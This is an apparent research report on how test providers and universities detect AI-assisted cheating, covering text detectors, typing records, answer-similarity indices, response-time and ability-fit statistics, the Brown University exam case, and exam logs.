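Most text detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect essays by people and by AI systems, measure features on which the two groups differ, and fit a statistical model that turns those features into a score for any new essay. A common feature is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text word by word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

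perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. If the model gave every word a 1 in 10 chance, the perplexity is 10. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so developers of AI detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. But people who write in plain, common words also produce text with low perplexity.

Some developers train a language model directly on labelled essays instead of using hand-picked features. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), these detectors are usually slightly more accurate on familiar kinds of essay, but their decisions are hard to explain and their accuracy can fall sharply on new essay questions. Hao works at ETS, which sells writing tests. AI companies could also watermark their systems' text by slightly biasing the choice of words in a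 way that matching software can recognise. This needs the companies' cooperation, and a text without a watermark may still come from AI.

A detector's score is also harder to check than a plagiarism report. According to the University of Kentucky's *AI detectors*, a plagiarism checker can show the matching source, whereas an AI detector gives only a statistical estimate.

Typing records can help distinguish composing from copying. People who compose tend to pause, go back and revise. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Crossley and colleagues in which people who typed out an existing text worked in long, unbroken bursts, with short pauses and few revisions. These differences separated copied essays from original ones with 99% accuracy.

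In 2023, the University of Reading in England told its markers to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the course, or cited sources that did not support the point.

### Invented students at Reading

That summer, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested the university's markers without telling them. They set up accounts for 33 invented students and submitted 63 answers written by GPT-4 to five psychology exams that students took at home. They did not edit the content of the answers, which made up about 5% of the submissions in each exam.

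Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions (6%) and mentioned AI in only two cases. With so few submissions, the true detection rate could be from about 2% to 15%. The undetected AI answers earned grades about half a degree class (roughly five percentage points) higher than those of real students. The exception was a final-year exam, where the only three AI submissions scored towards the bottom of the range.

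All four flagged submissions were sets of short answers. Markers flagged none of the 17 essays, even though the essay system included a plagiarism checker. This may be chance, since a 6% detection rate would produce no flags among 17 essays about a third of the time.

The rate may also be low because markers suspected some answers but did not flag them. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, suggests that academics may hesitate to flag an answer because they cannot easily verify their suspicion. The experiment could not measure false accusations, because nobody knew which of the real students had used AI. A test provider's markers would probably do no better than Reading's, since they read single answers by strangers and have no course to compare them with.

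### Detectors in 2023

Early tests of text detectors were discouraging. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) ran 54 documents through 14 detectors between March and May 2023. People wrote 18 of the documents, and software translated nine of these into English. ChatGPT wrote the other 36, and a person or a program then reworded 18 of them.

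On the strictest measure, no tool classified more than 76% of the documents correctly. The tools missed about 20% of the unedited AI texts and about half of the AI texts that a person had edited. GPTZero missed the fewest AI texts, three of 36, but flagged nine of the 18 human texts as AI-written. Turnitin, which many universities use, flagged no human texts but missed ten of the 36 AI texts, all of them reworded. With only 18 human texts tested, its true false-positive rate could still be about 15%.

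In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. In the published version, the average false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays was 61.3%, as Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023) reported. For the American essays it was about 5%. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91, so a university that ran all seven and acted on any flag would have suspected almost all of the TOEFL writers.

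The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, which supports Liang and colleagues' explanation that the detectors penalise a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT simplify the word choice in the American essays, and the flag rate rose from 5% to 57%. This result is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT had actually altered those essays. The two groups of essays also differed in ways other than the writers' first language, such as the writers' age and the task. The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure perplexity.

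### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved since then, though unevenly. Topaz and Bahl summarise a 2026 study by Van Vlasselaer and colleagues, who tested four detectors on 160 documents. A quarter were graduate theses from before ChatGPT, and a quarter were written entirely by OpenAI's Deep Research tool. The rest mixed human and AI sections, and in half of these the researchers also used AI to make the AI sections read more like student writing. The table shows the average share of the text that each detector attributed to AI.

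| Detector | Entirely AI | Mixed | Mixed and disguised | Entirely human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 100% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Pangram | 86% | 46% | 44% | 0% |
| Turnitin | 0% | 34% | 35% | 0% |
| Copyleaks | 14% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 14% | 22% | 21% | 2% |

Turnitin gives no exact figure for low scores, so its averages leave out 19 of the 40 entirely AI-written papers and some of the other papers. Even so, none of those 40 papers scored 20% or more. Three of the four detectors therefore did worst on the papers with the most AI text, probably because the entirely AI-written papers came from a more advanced system than the AI sections of the mixed ones.

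False positives were rare, and Pangram did well even on the disguised papers. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues still advised against basing any high-stakes decision on a detector alone. A detector that flagged none of the 40 human papers could still have a true false-positive rate of about 7%. Long theses are also quite different from timed exam answers.

Partial AI use remains difficult to measure. Lucky Atamhenwan tested Turnitin on 81 essays, some written by people, some by AI and some by both. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but it could overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. A test provider that wanted to allow light use but penalise heavy use could not rely on Turnitin's percentage estimate.

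Detectors are also less accurate on short texts. The business school Chicago Booth summarises a comparison in which GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram did reasonably well on medium and long texts but lost accuracy below 50 words. The fourth detector, the open-source RoBERTa, was often close to random guessing. *Trusting AI to detect AI* found acceptable results on long theses but systematic failures on short coursework. Test answers of only a sentence or two are therefore probably too short for reliable detection.

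Results for the same brand of detector can also conflict. GPTZero flagged half of the human documents in Weber-Wulff's test and almost nothing in Van Vlasselaer's. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* dropped GPTZero after a pilot because it often labelled human-written text as mainly AI. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that no universal accuracy figure exists. It cites a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 2%, or nearly 200 wrongly flagged people in a test with 10,000 honest candidates.

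### Detectors built for one test

A test provider has advantages over a university in detecting AI-written answers. It knows the essay questions in advance, sets the time limit, and has many real answers from its own candidates. It can therefore train a detector on the kind of writing it has to judge.

Hao tested detectors of AI-written essays using two public GRE essay questions. Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each wrote 200 essays on each question, and Hao compared these with 200 human essays. Hao trained a separate detector for each model, using perplexity as measured by GPT-2, and tested every detector on every model's essays. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random AI essay a more suspicious score than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

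Each detector did very well on essays from the model it was trained on. The detectors for five older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also scored above 0.8 on essays from the other four. But they did poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and the detectors for those two did poorly on essays from the older models. A detector trained on essays from all seven worked well on each. A provider can therefore keep up only by adding essays from each new model to the training data, and its detector will lag behind until it does.

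AUC is also a poor measure of rare false accusations because it averages performance over every possible threshold, while a provider would use only a strict one. Hao tested each detector on 100 human essays, so one wrongly flagged essay would mean a false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment did not include essays that people had edited, or any from Google's or Anthropic's models.

Hao also describes a method that works better for detecting partial AI use. The provider generates a large pool of AI essays for each question, perhaps 200, and checks candidates' submissions for substantial overlap with them. Hao and a colleague have built such a tool and filed for a patent on it. The provider can put the two texts side by side, which gives the candidate specific evidence to respond to. But the method works only with a small, fixed set of questions, and such tests are also the easiest to prepare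 for with memorised answers.

Memorised answers are already common in English tests. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes forums, influencers and preparation companies that promote essay templates for the Pearson Test of English (PTE). A good template has advanced vocabulary, plenty of linking phrases, varied sentences and few errors, as do many AI essays, so a detector may confuse the two. A provider may also object to templates, but a candidate who learned one at home has not used AI during the test.

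### The dispute over bias

The evidence is mixed on whether detectors are biased against non-native writers. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review from 2026, found six experiments in which detectors flagged as AI-written a median of 55.7% of human texts by non-native writers and 3.2% of those by native speakers. Hao cites two studies by an ETS team that included Hao. They used a much larger set of essays and found that carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Hao compares banning detectors to banning cars because of accidents.

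Both findings could be right. If a developer trains a detector on many essays by non-native writers, labelled as human, the detector stops treating plain vocabulary as a sign of AI. A general-purpose detector may have been trained on few such essays. ETS has an interest in showing that detection can work, but it also has the data to check, which most universities lack. A provider that buys a general detector cannot assume that ETS's result applies to it. It would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own candidates, separately for each first language and level of English, because nearly everyone who takes an English-language test is a non-native writer.

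### Typing records

Davalos and Zhang tested whether typing records show AI use. They used data from 1,447 writing sessions in which 63 paid writers composed stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The data recorded whether each piece of text came from the writer or the AI. No public data covered people pasting in whole AI essays, so they simulated 400 such sessions, in which nearly all the text arrived in one to three blocks and was then lightly edited.

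A classifier that used only features such as the size of bursts, pauses and deletions recognised the simulated sessions almost perfectly. It misclassified one of the 1,447 real sessions, or 0.07%. A simpler rule, based only on the largest burst of text, caught 97% of the simulated sessions but flagged 1.7% of the real ones. In a test with 10,000 honest candidates, the simpler rule would wrongly flag about 170 and the classifier about seven.

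The classifier was much worse at separating writers who had accepted several AI suggestions from those who had accepted few or none. Writers kept 93% of the AI's text, but it was scattered in small pieces between their own sentences. Davalos and Zhang see the classifier's weaker performance here as a strength because coursework often allows some AI help, but it is a serious gap for a test that bans AI.

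The near-perfect result also depends on the simulation, which defined cheating as large blocks of text appearing at once. If test software prevents pasting, that sign disappears, and the provider would have to look for retyped text, as in the experiment by Crossley and colleagues. The 0.07% comes from only 63 people, some of whom probably appeared in both the training and the test data. Davalos and Zhang also note that timing can be forged and that first- and second-language writers pause differently, so they want false-positive rates for each group before the method is used.

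Some honest candidates will look as if they are copying. A candidate who has memorised an essay types it fluently and revises little, and one who dictates because of a disability may produce text in blocks. Human reviewers do not reliably correct such errors. Duolingo found that its proctors at first rejected only half of the false copy-typing alerts.

### When cheating is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags if few candidates cheat. Let c be the share of candidates who use AI, s the share of those whom the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate. Then

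share of flags that are correct = (c × s) / (c × s + (1 − c) × f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI users and wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates. The table shows what happens among 10,000 candidates.

| Candidates who use AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,200 | 85 | 93% |
| 3% | 240 | 97 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |

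The top row resembles unsupervised coursework. Turnitin (2026), which sells a detector, reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% in 2023. That figure depends on the detector's errors and includes essays for which teachers allowed AI. A supervised test should have far fewer AI-written answers, which makes each flag less reliable. If 3% of candidates cheated and the false-positive rate were 55.7%, as in the review of non-native writers, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

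A provider rarely knows which row applies to it, because it cannot tell from the number of flags or rejected tests how many candidates cheated.

If 0.5% of candidates cheat, a detector that catches 80% of them would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 4,700 for 95% of its flags to be correct. To show that a detector had reached that rate, a provider would need to test it on about 14,000 answers known to be human, without a single false flag. None of the experiments above used nearly that many human answers. A large provider could run such a test on essays written before ChatGPT's release, although candidates' writing may have changed since.

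A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose that 0.5% of 10,000 candidates use AI, and that the provider also examines typing records. Each check catches 80% of AI users and wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates. About 32 AI users and one honest candidate would fail both checks, so 97% of the double flags would be correct. But a candidate who had memorised an essay could fail both for the same reason. If half of the honest candidates flagged by the first check also failed the typing check, about 50 honest candidates and 32 AI users would fail both, and only 39% of the double flags would be correct.

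### What a flag can justify

A flag justifies a closer look even when most flags are false, because a quick review does little harm to an honest candidate. At 0.5% cheating, a provider would review 140 of 10,000 answers. Reviewers could compare the text with the typing record, the video and the candidate's other answers, and check for unusual score patterns. They should know that most flagged candidates are probably honest, and they should ignore isolated highlighted sentences. Turnitin acknowledged a sentence-level false-positive rate of 4% in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. At that rate, a human-written essay of 25 sentences has a 64% chance of at least one false highlight if the errors are independent.

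A retest needs stronger grounds, such as a flag that a reviewer could not explain. Honest candidates lose time and may miss an application or visa deadline while the provider holds their score. The provider can reduce the harm by paying for a prompt, supervised retest and not recording an accusation. A lower score on the retest does not prove cheating either, since people's writing scores vary a good deal from one task to the next.

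A detector score alone cannot justify a penalty such as a ban or a report to a university. Turnitin tells customers not to use its score as the sole basis for action against a student. Universities that ignored such limits have lost complaints. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* describes a student's complaint that the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales partly upheld. The university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. In July 2025, the ombudsman published four cases about alleged AI misconduct, three of which it had upheld or partly upheld.

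Some critics oppose using detectors even to pick out answers for closer review. Glessmer (2026) quotes an article by Bassett and colleagues, who argue that AI detection exposes students to procedural injustice and that universities cannot secure unsupervised assessments anyway. This is persuasive for coursework, where a teacher often has only the essay and a student has no way to prove authorship. A test provider may also have a recording and a keystroke log, which can clear a candidate as well as incriminate one. A provider with neither is in much the same position as the teacher. To justify a penalty, a provider would need evidence that the candidate can examine and dispute, such as video of a second device or a long passage that matches an AI essay the provider can produce.

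## What score patterns and test logs can prove

Text detectors can't work on an answer that is a single letter, so providers of multiple-choice tests look for patterns across many answers. *Statistical techniques for studying anomaly in test results* reviews methods that check whether a candidate's answers fit their ability, and methods that compare one candidate's answers with another's. Computer-based tests also record how long each answer took, and some record what the candidate did on the screen.

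### Two candidates with the same wrong answers

Matching correct answers are weak evidence of copying, because two well-prepared candidates will agree on nearly all of them. Matching wrong answers are stronger evidence, since a question usually has several wrong options. Suppose candidates A and B each get 30 of 40 four-option questions right and choose the same wrong option on eight questions. The table compares them with an average pair of unrelated candidates who have the same scores and whose mistakes are random.

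| Outcome | A and B | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28 | 22.5 |
| Same wrong answer | 8 | 0.8 |
| Different answers | 4 | 16.7 |

*Harpp, Hogan, & Jennings (1996)*, an explainer from a testing software company, describes one of the simplest similarity indices, which divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions answered differently. The index's developers suggested flagging pairs at about 1.0 or above. A and B score 2.0, and the unrelated pair scores 0.05.

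This index ignores the fact that honest candidates tend to stumble on the same hard questions and fall for the same tempting options. The K-index, which ETS developed for its own tests, takes account of this by asking how likely the match would be by chance. Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, set out its theory. According to *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics*, the calculation treats one candidate as the source and the other as the suspected copier, and starts from the questions the source got wrong. For A and B, it works like this:

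1. A, the suspected source, has ten wrong answers.
2. B gave the same wrong answer on eight of those ten questions.
3. The provider estimates how often a candidate like B would match A's wrong answer on one question by chance. Suppose this is 25%.
4. The chance of eight or more matches out of ten is then about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,400.

The result depends heavily on the estimate in step 3. If tempting wrong options raised the chance of a match to 40%, the result would be 1 in 81. Two people with the same teacher or textbook may also share misconceptions, which makes them more likely to match than the average pair.

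The number of comparisons matters just as much. A test with 1,000 candidates has 499,500 possible pairs, so a threshold of 1 in 2,400 would flag about 200 honest pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (Lewis and Thayer, 1998) reports that ETS had based its K-index values on this correction since 1996. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 1% among the 499,500 pairs, the provider would have to ignore any match more likely than 1 in 50 million. A and B would not be flagged even if all ten of their errors matched, because the chance of that is about 1 in a million. But 1 in 2,400 would be a striking result if the seating plan had already given the provider a reason to compare only these two.

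Some indices also use correct answers. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* describes a search through 7,403 exams at the University of Porto. Its index compared the number of correct answers two students shared with the number expected from their scores, and it too corrected for the many comparisons. The M4 index, which Zopluoglu (2019) explains, calculates three probabilities for each question: that both candidates are right, that both choose the same wrong answer, and that they choose different answers.

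Even a good index reliably detects only extensive copying. Topaz and Bahl cite simulations by Wollack, whose index detected copying reliably only when the copier had taken at least 20% of the answers on an 80-question test (16 answers) or 30% on a 40-question test (12 answers).

### When the source is an AI system

*Examinee Collusion* points out that Wollack's index and the variants of the K-index assume that one candidate is the source and one or more others are copiers. When many candidates consult the same AI, each of them is a copier, and the source is missing from the data because the AI submits no answer sheet.

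Suppose an AI system gets 36 of 40 questions right, and 50 of 1,000 candidates copy all its answers. Any two of them share only four wrong answers. If an honest candidate has a 25% chance of giving each of those wrong answers, the probability of matching all four is 1 in 256, so a matching pair is not unusual among 1,000 candidates. But only about four honest candidates should give all four wrong answers by chance, and the provider finds 54 candidates who did. It can then be confident that there was a common source, though this could also be a leaked answer key, and it cannot tell which of the 54 are honest.

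Some researchers look for clusters of similar answer sheets instead of similar pairs. *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection* compares three such methods. A provider could also answer its own test with the leading AI systems and treat each result as a possible source. With ten systems and 1,000 candidates, it would make 10,000 comparisons instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair of candidates, so it could use a much looser threshold. But the same system can answer differently each time, and a candidate may have used a system the provider did not try.

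Neither approach works against an AI system that makes no mistakes. An index of shared errors has nothing to count, and the candidate's answers look like those of any excellent candidate. Some tests already face this problem, since two leading models have got full marks on the Korean entrance exam.

Planted wrong answers, which Integrity Shield hides in exam files, are a way around this. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, planted them in the images of multiple-choice questions instead, picking each one at random in advance. They started only with questions that the systems normally got right. Each question then adds to or subtracts from the evidence according to two probabilities, p that the AI gives the planted answer and q that an honest student does:

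- If the student gave the planted answer, multiply the odds of copying by p / q.
- If not, multiply them by (1 − p) / (1 − q).

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, 12 planted answers on 20 questions would be about three million times as likely if the student copied as if the student worked alone. If the planted answers were more tempting than the teacher thought, and q was really 0.3, that result would be only about 47 times as likely.

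This sensitivity is the main reason to be cautious about the results. For a 20-question assignment covering several Claude, Gemini and GPT models, Braun and colleagues calculated that the method would catch at least 95% of students who copied throughout and flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest ones. The figure for honest students depends on a teacher's estimates of q, which a provider would have to replace with pretest data. If 1% of candidates copied throughout, about 92% of flags would be correct, by the rare-event calculation used for text detectors. The method does not target candidates who use AI for only a few questions.

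### Answers that do not fit a candidate's ability

Ability-fit checks look at one candidate at a time. Under the Rasch model, a candidate should mostly get the easier items right and the harder ones wrong. If a candidate gets three of five items right, the expected pattern from easiest to hardest is right, right, right, wrong, wrong. A simple statistic counts the pairs of items in which the candidate missed the easier one and got the harder one right. The expected pattern has no such pairs, while missing the two easiest items and getting the other three right produces six, the maximum possible.

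Guessing and copying can both produce such patterns, and older chatbots apparently could too. According to Florida State University, its researchers Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson used fit statistics to identify ChatGPT's answers to chemistry exams with almost 100% accuracy. ChatGPT sometimes got every easy question wrong and every hard one right. But Strugatski and Alexandron, who took the idea further, pointed out that the two researchers had tested only ChatGPT 3.5.

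In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) mixed chatbot answers with human answers to a chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and to 20 questions from an Israeli university entrance exam with more than 4,800 candidates. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered both tests 20 times. When the chatbots made up 5% of the group, all four fit statistics were clearly higher for them than for people. At 10% nearly all the differences remained, but at 25% most had disappeared.

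These statistics compare each candidate with the group, so if a quarter of the answers come from AI, the questions AI answers well start to look easy for everybody. A provider that takes its item difficulties from supervised pretests should be less exposed to this distortion than a teacher who has only the class's own answers. Strugatski and Alexandron showed that chatbots as a group fit worse, but not how many honest candidates a provider would flag if it used these statistics on individuals. Candidates with learning disabilities, for instance, can have unusual answer patterns without any outside help.

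A follow-up from the same research group, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues' *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for the items that cause the misfit by comparing students with six chatbots, allowing for overall ability. On a chemistry question with an incomplete diagram of particles, students were right 92% of the time and the chatbots only 48%. On a question about the conservation of matter, the chatbots were right 98% of the time and the students 48%. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The more common of their two methods still flagged many items in these comparisons, while the other was much more stable.

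Three of the six chatbots were newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, and most of these did very well. This undermines ability-fit checks, because a candidate with full marks cannot have an unusual pattern of errors. The checks are also weak in an adaptive test like the NCLEX, where the candidate has a close to even chance on most items, so neither a right nor a wrong answer is surprising.

### Unusual response times

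Response times can provide evidence of cheating that right and wrong answers do not. A typical model predicts how long a candidate should take from the item's usual time and the candidate's usual speed. If most people need 80 seconds for an item and a candidate generally takes 25% less time than others, the expected time is 60 seconds. A correct answer in ten seconds would be about 4.5 standard deviations faster than expected, given a typical spread of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale that such models use. One such answer might be a lucky guess, but thirty of them suggest preknowledge of the items.

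Help from AI may produce a quite different pattern of response times. Passing on a question and reading the reply takes time, so a candidate could be slow on easy items and quick on hard ones, or take about the same time on everything. The ALEKS study found a speed-up by averaging over millions of responses, and no single student's times would have shown it.

Testing these checks is difficult because providers rarely know who cheated. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) used answers and response times from a real licensing test with 170 items and 1,624 candidates. The provider had flagged 41 candidates, or 2.5%, based on data analysis and an investigation. The researchers used these flags to check their method but warned that the provider might have missed some cheaters. If a new method flags someone outside the 41, it could have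 made a mistake or found a cheater the provider missed.

Experiments avoid this problem, but their results can depend on how researchers simulate the cheating. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* tested old and new indicators on exams in which researchers had induced some of the cheating. They simulated preknowledge and collusion, and acknowledged this limitation. An indicator that works well on those kinds of cheating may miss candidates who use AI.

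### The Brown University exam

The best-known attempt to prove AI cheating from scores comes from Brown University in the United States. In spring 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave his welfare economics class a take-home midterm for the first time, after a shooting on campus the previous December. Students had eleven hours for a two-hour exam and promised not to use their notes. Enrolment was 86, up from the usual 30 or so. The average score was 96 out of 100, although Serrano had tried to make the exam harder than earlier ones, which had averaged between 65 and 80. Many students proved one result with the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced.

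Serrano then announced a supervised final, and only the final would count if its grades did not roughly match the midterm's (Fortune, 2026). Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of the 27 had perfect midterm scores. Among the 59 who took the final, the average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI.

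Critics offered several innocent explanations:

- Students do better with more time and less anxiety.
- The final may have been harder.
- The take-home format may have attracted weaker students.
- Students who were lucky on the midterm would tend to do worse the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Several things changed between the exams, so comparing the two averages cannot settle this argument. Topaz and Bahl instead checked whether the students who did best on the midterm also did best on the final. If the final was harder and more stressful for everyone, most students' scores should drop by a similar amount, and their ranking should stay roughly the same.

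The simulations used generous values for the explanations, such as a 20-point advantage for the take-home format, and accounted for the 100-point ceiling and the loss of 27 students. They produced a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 between the two exams, but the correlation in the real class was 0.06. Individual changes in the real class ranged from a gain of four points to a loss of 100, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, about twice what the simulations predicted.

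A permutation test checks whether a correlation of 0.06 differs from chance without assuming any model of ability. A computer randomly reassigns the 59 final scores among the students and recalculates the correlation with their midterm scores. In 100,000 shuffles, 95% of the correlations lay between −0.25 and 0.26. The observed 0.06 is well inside that range, so midterm scores did not detectably predict final scores.

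A test on 59 students can easily miss a weak link, so Topaz and Bahl ran it on simulated classes where they had set the strength of the link. The test found the link 93% of the time when the recorded correlation was about 0.41, but only 23% of the time when it was about 0.16. The null result is strong evidence against the link that the innocent explanations predict, but a weak link remains possible.

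They also used a mixture model, which treats the class as a blend of two kinds of score pair:

probability of a pair = q × (chance if the two scores are unrelated) + (1 − q) × (chance if both reflect the same ability)

The value of q that makes the 59 pairs most likely is 0.965. This does not mean that 96.5% of students cheated. When Topaz and Bahl fitted the model to simulated classes in which nobody had cheated, q averaged between 0.16 and 0.85, depending on the scenario. A simpler model with no link between the exams and no separate groups of students fitted the real scores just as well.

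### Why the scores cannot settle the cause

In this analysis, most of the innocent explanations fit the real pattern poorly. Even simulations that matched both class averages exactly reproduced it only if the exams mostly measured luck. When students' abilities could change by very different amounts, at most two of 300 simulated classes matched it.

One innocent explanation remains, which is that the final tested knowledge almost unrelated to the midterm's. The link between the two sets of scores would then have disappeared without any cheating. In simulations with no overlap between the exams, 41% of classes had a correlation as low and a spread as wide as the real class. So little overlap seems unlikely at Brown, since one professor wrote both exams for one course and no public account describes different material, but the scores alone can't rule it out. They also can't distinguish AI use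 from collusion between students, and some study partners had handed in nearly identical papers with identical errors.

The scores also don't show which students cheated. A student who wrote an honest midterm and then panicked on the final could have the same pair of scores as one who copied everything, and a student who used AI but also knew the subject could have done well on both exams. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* went beyond this evidence by suggesting, from a chart of the scores, that only two students had probably worked without AI. Topaz and Bahl declined to publish probabilities for individual students because readers would mistake them for evidence of cheating. They also made no estimate for the full class because the 27 students who left have no final scores.

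Serrano cancelled the midterm for everyone, made the final worth 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark to 40. According to TechSpot, the university's academic code committee later asked for a separate complaint against each student, with copies of the exams. Both responses fit the evidence. Scores can show that an exam failed to rank students, which may justify cancelling it, even though this disadvantages honest students somewhat. Penalizing a student requires evidence about that student, such as an argument in their paper that they cannot explain.

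A test provider could use the same method by retesting a random sample of home candidates in a centre and comparing the two sets of scores. Because it builds both versions to the same test plan and places them on one scale, it could, unlike a professor, largely rule out a harder exam or different material as the reason for any difference.

### What candidates do on the screen

Test software can also log a candidate's actions, which gives a provider evidence about individuals that a pair of scores does not. In *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams Through Behavior Analytics*, Akçapınar (2025) examined the logs of 52 first-year students at a Turkish university. The students took a programming exam of 25 multiple-choice questions in a computer laboratory, some on their own computers, while the instructor supervised. The software showed the questions in random order and allowed 90 seconds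 per question.

Akçapınar counted how often each student selected text, right-clicked or left the exam window, since using AI on the same computer often involves these actions. A clustering program sorted the students into six groups. Seventeen students, or 33%, were in four groups with suspicious patterns, whose average scores ranged from 57 to 83 points. The 34 students with no suspicious pattern averaged 41. The remaining student scored 32 and often selected text, which some students do as they read, but did nothing else suspicious.

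*Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) applied a stricter definition to the same exam. A question counted as suspicious if the student copied text, right-clicked or left the exam window while it was on the screen, and students with at least five such questions were "high-risk". This gave 23 high-risk students (44%) instead of 17, so the number depends on the rule even when the logs are the same. The two groups were still fairly clearly separated, as 25 students had no suspicious questions, four had one or two, and none had three or four.

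Thirteen of the 23 high-risk students scored 80 or more, while the best low-risk student scored 76. The high-risk students had also handed in an average of four assignments during the first eight weeks, compared with nearly nine for the low-risk students. It is hard to think of an innocent reason why students who did less work and kept leaving the exam window would score so much higher. Still, nobody confirmed that any of them had cheated. The labels record forbidden actions, and a student who left the window could have opened a chatbot, a search engine or their own notes.

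Logs are most useful for deciding which parts of a test session to review. A reviewer can check the moments when a candidate left the test window against the video, response times and answers. But a candidate who uses a second device may leave no trace in the log, so a log with no suspicious activity does not prove that the candidate didn't cheat.

The 2026 study also tested whether course activity in the first eight weeks could predict which students would be high-risk in the final. The best model classified 38 of the 52 students correctly (73%), compared with 56% if every student were labelled low-risk. The model found 14 of the 23 high-risk students and wrongly flagged five of the 29 others. Akçapınar recommends using such predictions to offer students help, not to discipline them. Admission and licensing bodies rarely have such records, and using them to decide whom to investigate would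 treat candidates as suspects before they had sat the test.

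## Item theft, AI-made imitations and larger item banks

Checks on answer patterns can reveal only after the test that candidates saw the items beforehand. Providers also try to make advance knowledge less useful, mainly by building item banks too large for anyone to memorize. Generative AI can help providers fill those banks, but also help candidates imitate the items.

### Why a leaked item loses its value

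A candidate who has seen an item before the test may answer it from memory, which makes a correct answer weaker evidence of ability. Suppose half of all candidates would normally get an item right. If 30% have seen it and remember the answer, 65% will get it right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), and the item will look about 0.6 logits easier than it is. If the provider keeps the old difficulty estimate, it will overrate candidates who had seen the item. If it calculates a new one, honest candidates will lose credit, as they do when pretest answers had AI help. Providers usually withdraw the item, which wastes the writing, reviews and pretest answers that went into it.

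Stealing enough test items to be useful takes organisation. Imitating them would be much easier if a chatbot could use the provider's published syllabus to write close copies of the secret items.

### Imitations made from public information

Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, tested part of this idea on the certification exam for American family doctors. Wang works for the board that runs the exam, and Lottridge for the testing company Cambium Assessment. The researchers chose four topics from the exam and matched each to a public description of a family doctor's work. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only that description and a request for a question in the style of the exam. Each model wrote ten questions per topic, for a total of 120. GPT-4o then wrote another 40 using the board's confidential writing guidelines,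 detailed test plan and sample live items.

To compare the two sets, the researchers used BioBERT and PubMedBERT, two language models trained on medical text, to turn each question into a list of 768 numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of how large the numbers are. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. Wang and colleagues counted 0.65 or more as high similarity and 0.90 or more as a near-duplicate. The table gives the average similarity between simple-prompt and confidential-material questions across the three AI systems.

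| Exam topic | Public description | BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Managing high blood pressure | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Flu and other viral pneumonia | Managing fever or cough | 0.64 | 0.81 |
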